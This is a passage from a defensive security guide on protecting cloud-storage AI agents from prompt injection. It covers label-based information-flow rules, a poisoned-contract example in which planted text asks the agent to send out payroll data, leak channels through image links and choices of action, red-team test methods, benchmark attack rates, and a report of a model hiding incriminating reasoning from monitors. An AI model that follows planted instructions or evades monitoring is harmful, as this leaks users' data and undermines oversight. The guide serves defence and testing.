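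Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows that the rule also prevents accidents. For example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about those figures. Only people allowed to read both emails may read a reply based on them. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own.

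A web server that isn't on an approved list counts as a destination anyone can read, so the rule also covers hidden routes such as image addresses, as long as the software checks the address before loading it.

### A poisoned contract

Suppose the manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's contract, save the summary, and email the supplier answers to the questions on the last page. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address, and one of the questions is how much the staff are paid.

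The first instruction fails because the plan has no call that sends anything to that address. The salary question is harder to stop because the plan already includes a search for the answers and an email to the supplier. The agent may therefore find the payroll file while following its plan exactly. The readers rule then determines whether the data leaves.

The manager, the finance director, a purchasing clerk and the supplier may read the contract. Only the manager and the director may read the payroll file.

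| What the agent tries to do | Who may read all the sources | Who can read the destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the contract summary in an internal folder | Manager, director, clerk, supplier | Manager, director | Allowed |
| Email salaries to the supplier | Manager, director | Supplier | Refused |
| Save a note based on both files in the purchasing folder | Manager, director | Manager, clerk | Refused |
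| Load an image from an unknown server, with the contract price in its address | Manager, director, clerk, supplier | Anyone | Refused |
| Save a summary with a false bank account number | Manager, director, clerk, supplier | Manager, director | Allowed |

The false account number gets through because the rule only controls who can read information and doesn't check whether it is true. Costa and colleagues also have a trust rule, which allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and its arguments come from trusted sources. But the text of a summary always comes from the contract, so a policy for saving summaries has to exempt that text and apply the trust rule only to the tool, the folder and the file name.

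If the summary keeps its untrusted label, a payment tool can still later reject an account number taken from it.

Developers can require outgoing messages to meet both rules or accept either one. Accepting either lets the manager deliberately send payroll figures to an outside accountant who can't open the file, but it is easier to get wrong. Microsoft's sample policy for posting in Teams allows a message if the agent's context was trusted, without checking where the message's content came from. In a system that hides untrusted text in variables, the context can stay trusted while an injection controls the content. A similar policy for email would let the salaries reach the supplier. A storage agent should therefore check where each message's text came from as well as whether the context is trusted.

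### When the next step depends on the file

These designs work best when the user's request determines every step. A request to do whatever is on a to-do list doesn't determine the steps, because the agent has to read the list to know which tools to use. Costa and colleagues classified only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks as ones where the choice of tools depends on what the agent reads, compared with about 43 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker who plants an injection wants the agent to do.

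For some of these tasks, the agent only needs to choose from a limited set of answers. For example, it can sort incoming files into "invoice", "contract" and "other", and follow a different prepared plan for each. *Twin Agent* (2026) allows more flexibility by having one agent explore the untrusted text and pass short hints to a second agent that acts. Longer hints make the second agent more useful but leave more room for an injection.

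Prudentia can instead ask the user to vouch for a text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort but makes the single decision much more important. A user who skims the email may miss an eleventh task hidden in white type. The software should show the full text, including anything hidden, before it asks.

### Labels that spread

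Suppose an agent looking for a contract opens the board's minutes, which only the manager and the director may read. Everything it writes afterwards carries that restriction, even if it uses nothing from the minutes, so it can no longer share a contract summary with the purchasing clerk. Trust labels spread the same way. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that once untrusted text enters the agent's context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless someone explicitly removes it.

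If labels stay with saved files, the problem can grow over months. A report based on a restricted summary is restricted too, and so is next quarter's report based on that one. Eventually employees may have to approve so many exceptions that they stop reading the requests.

Developers can slow this down by hiding text in variables, labelling each field of a result separately, and counting only the files the agent read. A company can help by starting a new session for each job.

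Someone also has to be able to lift a restriction, for example when a company publishes previously confidential figures. Kolluri and colleagues have the user approve each message rather than lift the restriction for a whole text at once, because whether lifting it is appropriate depends on the situation.

### Policies that someone has to write

Developers can already try this approach in some Microsoft products, though the features are experimental. FIDES has been part of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, since version 1.3.0. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server and to make the command-line version of GitHub Copilot support them. For other MCP servers, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels and policies.

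To use the gateway with Dropbox or Google Drive, a company has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy for the tool. For a plugin with 24 tools, that means 72 items to prepare and then review whenever the tools change.

Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a file-reading tool gets almost no protection from either rule. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

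Storage services already record who can open each file, so the readers' labels could come from those records, but any mistakes in the sharing settings would carry over. If someone has shared the payroll folder with the whole company by mistake, the rule allows an agent to send salary data to any employee.

Deciding which files to trust is harder. GitHub's server labels content from private repositories as trusted. Applying the same rule to cloud storage would mean trusting every internal folder, including those where employees save suppliers' attachments. A safer policy is to treat a file as untrusted unless the company knows its own staff wrote it, though more tasks will then need approval.

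### Leaks through the choice of action

An agent can reveal confidential information without copying it. Suppose a manager asks the agent to save a note called "Review" in a shared folder if any salary is above £100,000. Anyone who can open the folder can then tell whether there is such a salary by checking for the note.

FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues explain that closing the gap completely would, in effect, require barring the agent from writing anywhere public after it reads anything confidential. CaMeL has a similar gap. Injected text can't add steps to the plan, but it can affect which planned steps the agent takes.

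Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a related flaw in how CaMeL tracks its labels. For example, a program might set an answer to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a confidential condition is true. If the condition is false, the interpreter never runs the line that would mark the answer as confidential, so the "no" keeps its public label even though it reveals that the condition is false.

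Each such leak is tiny, but twenty yes-or-no answers can together identify one value among about a million, which is enough for an exact salary. An attacker would need a plan that already makes such choices, or a task that runs many times. This risk is much smaller than the risk from an agent that can email the whole payroll file. Reviewers should mainly look for scheduled tasks that check a confidential file and then write somewhere that outsiders can see.

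### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply a simpler rule without installing any new software. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta and added the ability to change things, so the rule also covers an agent that can overwrite files but not send them anywhere.

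An assistant that searches the manager's files, reads suppliers' contracts and saves summaries has all three properties. The company could remove one by letting the assistant read only files from trusted authors, having it show summaries in the chat instead of saving them, or giving it a separate account that contains nothing private. If none of these suits the job, a person has to approve each summary before the assistant saves it, whereas a system with labels could save it automatically.

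In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to the third arrangement, which combines untrustworthy input with the ability to change things. Meta's diagram had marked this combination as safe, but he pointed out that it can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that sees only suppliers' files could still save a false invoice in a folder that the accounts department uses. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

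*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) calls it a rule of thumb, and Meta itself says following it is not enough. A user may confirm a warning without reading it, and the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in an answer. The rule is most useful as a first check on a proposed connection, because a reviewer needs only a list of the agent's tools and sources to apply it.

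### Malicious plugins and stolen tokens

CaMeL and FIDES assume the tools are not malicious. Kolluri and colleagues exclude attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description, because the planning model treats descriptions as trusted. A malicious storage plugin could use its description to influence the plan before any checks begin. It could also copy every file it handles while the interpreter records an ordinary read. If the plugin supplies its own labels, it could mark a poisoned file as trusted.

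Labels offer more protection when the malicious plugin is a different one, such as a weather service connected to the same assistant. If the developer labels the weather plugin's results as untrusted, they can't trigger an email from the user's account. If the developer also counts the plugin's operator as a reader, the agent can't send the plugin payroll data. The developer or the company, not the plugin, has to set both labels, and someone still has to check the plugin's description.

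Isolation helps with plugins that run on the company's own computers. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* describes a system that runs every agent and tool in its own compartment. Its operating system's core allows only the connections each task needs. A malicious plugin in one of these compartments couldn't reach another plugin's files, but it could still misuse the files the agent gives it.

None of these designs protects against a stolen token, because the thief bypasses the agent and its checks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing what its holder is authorised to do.

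## Testing the defences, watching for misuse and responding

A limit can look right in the settings and still fail in use. In the Google Sheets attack, the attacker's script ran even though the user had turned off automatic edits. A company can find many of these failures by testing its own setup with harmless injections. It also needs logs to detect attacks it didn't foresee, and a plan for cutting off the agent's access.

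### A test on an account with no real files

The tester creates a new storage account, fills it with invented files, and connects it to the model and plugin that employees use, with the same scopes, settings and limits. The test needs:

- about twenty decoy files that look confidential, each with its own marker, a random string that appears nowhere else
- poisoned files that ask for something harmless, such as opening a decoy, sending its marker to the tester, or creating an empty file with a certain name
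- a monitored destination, meaning a web server, a mailbox and a second storage account that the tester controls and that record whatever arrives
- ordinary tasks, such as summarising a contract, which the tester runs both with and without the poisoned files

Before the first trial, the tester should turn off the outbound limits and openly ask the agent to send a marker to the destination. If the marker doesn't arrive, the recording is broken, and a clean result in a later trial wouldn't show that the defences worked.

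Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes testing with the strongest possible attacks, because weak ones reveal little. Google also runs each attack against many different conversation histories, since a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had been discussing. A smaller company can similarly vary the user's task, the type of file and the position of the injection, and reword injections that fail. Each trial should start with a fresh copy of the account and an empty memory, so one trial can't affect the next.

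The destination should keep recording for at least a day. In one of the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the data left up to eight minutes after the chat ended. The tester should also open the agent's messages and files in the programs that employees use, because these may load images or preview links.

### Scoring reading, leaving and writing

| Score | What counts as a failure | Standard for a pass |
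|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent opens a decoy that the task did not require | No failures outside the permitted folders; inside them, a rate that the company chose before the test |
| Leaving | A decoy's contents, or a working link to it, reach the monitored destination | No failures |
| Writing | The agent creates, changes, moves, shares or deletes something against the rules | No failures |

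A single combined score can hide a serious weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions could cause mistakes. With its default confirmation policy, GPT-6 Astra had an overall failure rate of 3.0 per cent. It never took a destructive action, but it leaked data in 4.5 per cent of the relevant cases.

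The model may translate, encode or summarise a marker, so the tester should look at everything that arrives, not just search for the exact string. Giving each decoy a distinctive invented fact, such as an unusual salary, also helps.

The agent also has to complete nearly as many ordinary tasks as it did before the company added the limits. Otherwise an agent that refuses every request would pass.

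The tester should note whether the user could have seen the harmful action. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded.

If the model refuses an injected instruction during a test, the plugin's limits aren't tested, and a broken one can be missed. The tester should therefore also send forbidden calls directly to the plugin, as a model that fully followed the instruction would. A few calls of each kind are enough, because a rule such as rejecting links that anyone can open should work every time. Measuring how often the model follows injected instructions takes many more trials.

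### What a number of trials can show

PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork worked in all five trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of five successes in five trials is p⁵. The lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5 per cent:

p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

The true rate could therefore be as low as about 48 per cent. That is still far too high for a storage agent, so five trials can be enough to reject a defence.

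It takes many more trials to show that a defence works. If an attack fails in all n trials, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at a one-sided 95 per cent confidence level, is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no successful attacks, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials, also with no successes.

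A rate of 1 per cent may sound low, but an attacker can send many files. If the agent reads 200 poisoned files and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which real attempts often aren't.

According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time in a graphical interface without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached that level by about the eighth. It probably rose more slowly because some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt.

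Suppose one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who puts one randomly chosen wording in 200 files has only a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker who first tests wordings on their own account can find the one that works and then succeed with the first file. The 87 per cent figure is therefore a useful warning about repeated attempts, but a determined attacker may do better and a careless one much worse.

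The same problem affects the company's own test. If its 300 trials consist of ten wordings repeated thirty times each, it may in effect have tested only ten attacks. In the extreme case where each wording always works or always fails, about 26 per cent of wordings could still succeed even if none did in the test.

### How current models score

OpenAI and Anthropic publish injection results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so they may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

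OpenAI and Anthropic also report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan. OpenAI's version contains 1,810 attacks selected from contests earlier in 2026. The Decoder gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding test of Claude Fable 5 in which attackers adapted to the model.

*FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are based on methods PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. The leaderboard is marked k=5, which normally means five runs of each case.

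| Model and test | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal test | Average per attempt | Automated attacker, also used in training | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No, selected attacks from earlier contests | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No, selected attacks from earlier contests | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No, selected attacks from earlier contests | 2.0% |
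| Claude Fable 5, coding test | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, FrontierBreach | 5 | Attacks generated from known methods | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, FrontierBreach | 5 | Attacks generated from known methods | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierBreach | 5 | Attacks generated from known methods | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, FrontierBreach | 5 | Attacks generated from known methods | 10.0% |

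Attack success rates against GPT-6 Astra range from 0.21 to 8.5 per cent, partly because the number of attempts differed. At 0.21 per cent per attempt, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The rest of the gap is probably because people had refined the attacks behind the higher figure in a contest. Even at 0.21 per cent, an attacker who planted 200 poisoned files would have about a 34 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

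The results don't reliably rank the models. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks. In FrontierBreach, the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about 4 percentage points each, so their order could be due to chance. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and designed its benchmark to find attacks that work on leading models.

The differences between model generations are much clearer. On FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3 per cent of cases and against Grok 4.5 in 91.4 per cent. A company whose plugin switches to an older or cheaper model for some tasks should test that model too.

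Anthropic's more recent models appear to have kept or extended these gains. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, so a good injection score doesn't mean the model will stop an employee who deliberately misuses the agent.

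These figures are weak evidence about cloud storage in particular. OpenAI's breakdown of the Gray Swan attacks covers coding, computer use and general tool use, and Anthropic's covers coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI used to publish a separate "Connectors" test but dropped it because recent models scored almost perfectly. AgentDojo's successor, MultiAgentDojo, includes tasks with files, but GPT-5.5 already resisted all its injections.

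Adaptive attacks have beaten many published defences. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that defences that had worked well against fixed attacks were also weak against adaptive ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability depends on how many poisoned files arrive, which files the agent can open and what the software around it blocks. A company can use published scores to choose a model, but only the company's own test covers its plugin and limits.

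### What to log

An agent that works with the user's permissions usually appears in the storage service's records as the user. PromptArmor notes that Copilot Cowork runs under the user's delegated identity. Suppose the office manager asks for a summary of a supplier's contract, and an injection makes the agent open the payroll file and share it:

| What the storage log shows | What the agent's log adds |
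|---|---|
| The manager opened the supplier's contract | The manager asked for a summary of it |
| The manager opened the payroll file | The agent opened it during the same request, just after reading a contract from outside the company |
| The manager created a link to the payroll file | The manager had not asked for a link, and nobody approved it |

An investigator who had only the storage log might suspect the manager. Even with Google's agent attribution, the log would not show why the agent acted.

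The agent's log should therefore contain:

- the user's request, with a number that links it to everything the agent did in response
- each file the agent read, including its version, its owner and whether it came from outside
- each tool call, with its inputs, its result, any approval, and the outside text that the model had read by then
- the full address or recipient of anything that left, and the account that received it
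- each change in sharing, with the permissions before and after

Nobody can be certain what caused a plugin call, because any text in the model's context may have influenced it. The model's written reasoning is weak evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than its predecessor could and was less likely to include incriminating information, though mainly in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Recording which files the model had read is safer, because ordinary software can do that without relying on the model's account.

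The log of outgoing data should include search terms. It will contain confidential text, so the company should limit who can read it, remove any access tokens, and store it where the agent can't change it.

The company also needs the storage log, because downloads made with a stolen token appear there without a matching call in the agent's log. Comparing the two logs is one of the best ways to detect a stolen token, but it won't reveal the operator of a malicious plugin copying files.

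### Warning signs and false alarms

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a decoy file in a real account | An injection is making it search for secrets | A broad search, a backup program or a malware scanner |
| The agent searches for passwords or keys during an unrelated task | An injection has changed the task | An employee is looking for the password policy |
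| The agent reads an outside file, then contacts a new address | Data may be leaving | The user asked it to check a supplier's website |
| The agent shares a file soon after reading text from outside | An injection chose the recipient | A client asked for the file and the user agreed |
| A file appears in a folder that agents load as instructions | Someone has planted a skill | An employee saved a new skill |
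| The storage log shows downloads that the agent's log lacks | Someone has stolen the token | Delayed records, or requests that the plugin repeated after an error |
| A token comes into use from an unfamiliar network | Someone has stolen the token | The vendor moved its servers |

Attacks are rare, so even a fairly accurate alert can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose employees run 20,000 agent sessions a month and two of them are attacks. A rule that catches both attacks but flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions will produce about 200 false alarms. Staff may stop investigating alerts, just as people stop reading approval prompts.

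Combining signs can reduce false alarms. If only 0.05 per cent of harmless sessions involve an outside file followed by both a confidential file and a new destination, a rule that requires all three will produce about ten false alarms a month. But the rule will miss an attack that uses a familiar destination, such as an attacker's account on a storage service the company already uses. A few signs are worth checking every time, including an unexpected skill and any download missing from the agent's log.

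### Responding in order

The company should respond when it has good reason to suspect an attack, without waiting for proof. Revoking a token means the user has to spend a few minutes reconnecting, but a thief with a working token could copy thousands of files in that time.

1. Revoke the token at the storage provider. An administrator should check every employee's account for the same application and search by its identifier, since a name or store listing can disappear. According to Help Net Security, Vercel published the identifier of the application used in its breach so that others could look for it. By then, the related Chrome extension had been gone from the store for more than three weeks.

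2. Disable the plugin for the whole organisation, so that nobody reconnects it, and stop any scheduled tasks that use it. PromptArmor lists the controls under Apps in ChatGPT's workspace settings and under Connectors in Claude's organisation settings. For Copilot Cowork, its May 2026 guide recommends blocking the agent, turning off Anthropic as a provider and leaving Microsoft's preview programme, so that reversing one setting doesn't restore access.

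3. Expire every shared link that the agent created since the first suspicious event. Remove any people it invited and close any file requests it opened. Assume that someone has already downloaded any file whose pre-authenticated link leaked.

4. Preserve the logs from the storage service, the chat product and the plugin before they expire. Keep a copy of the suspected poisoned file, its sharing history and the plugin's version. If two people are available, one can start this while the other revokes the token.

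5. Replace any passwords and keys in files that the agent opened or that a thief could have reached with the token. Then check whether anyone has used them. Vercel told affected customers to replace their credentials and also to look for unexpected activity and deployments.

6. Search for planted files. Start with everything the plugin created, changed or moved during the incident, then check the folders that agents load as instructions and any memory the assistant keeps. Restore clean versions, but keep copies of the altered ones as evidence. Other agents should not read the affected folders until someone has finished.

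7. Notify the people affected, including those whose data leaked and colleagues who may have opened a planted file. If the agent altered payment details, call the accounts department at once. Under EU and UK data protection law, a company usually has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Why removing the plugin may not end its access

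When a user removes a plugin from a chat product, the product may delete only its own copy of the token. The permission the user granted is stored at Google, Microsoft or Dropbox and can remain valid there, so anyone who copied the token earlier can keep using it.

Disconnecting an outside company's plugin from Claude or ChatGPT may cancel the chat product's token for the company's server but not the server's own token for the storage account. The user therefore also has to remove the application in the storage account's settings. If the plugin has tenant-wide permission at Microsoft, an administrator has to remove it.

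Even revoking access at the provider may not take effect immediately. The OAuth standard recommends, but doesn't require, that revoking a refresh token also revokes the access tokens issued from it. If a provider revokes only the refresh token, a stolen access token could keep working until it expires, which may take several hours, depending on the provider.

Before connecting real files, an administrator should check the documentation of both the chat product and the storage provider to learn whether disconnecting the plugin revokes its access grant, how quickly revocation takes effect, and whether it covers every token issued to the application. The administrator can check part of this with the test account by removing the plugin from the chat product and then looking at the storage account's list of connected applications. If the plugin is still listed, the company's response plan has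 to include removing it there too.
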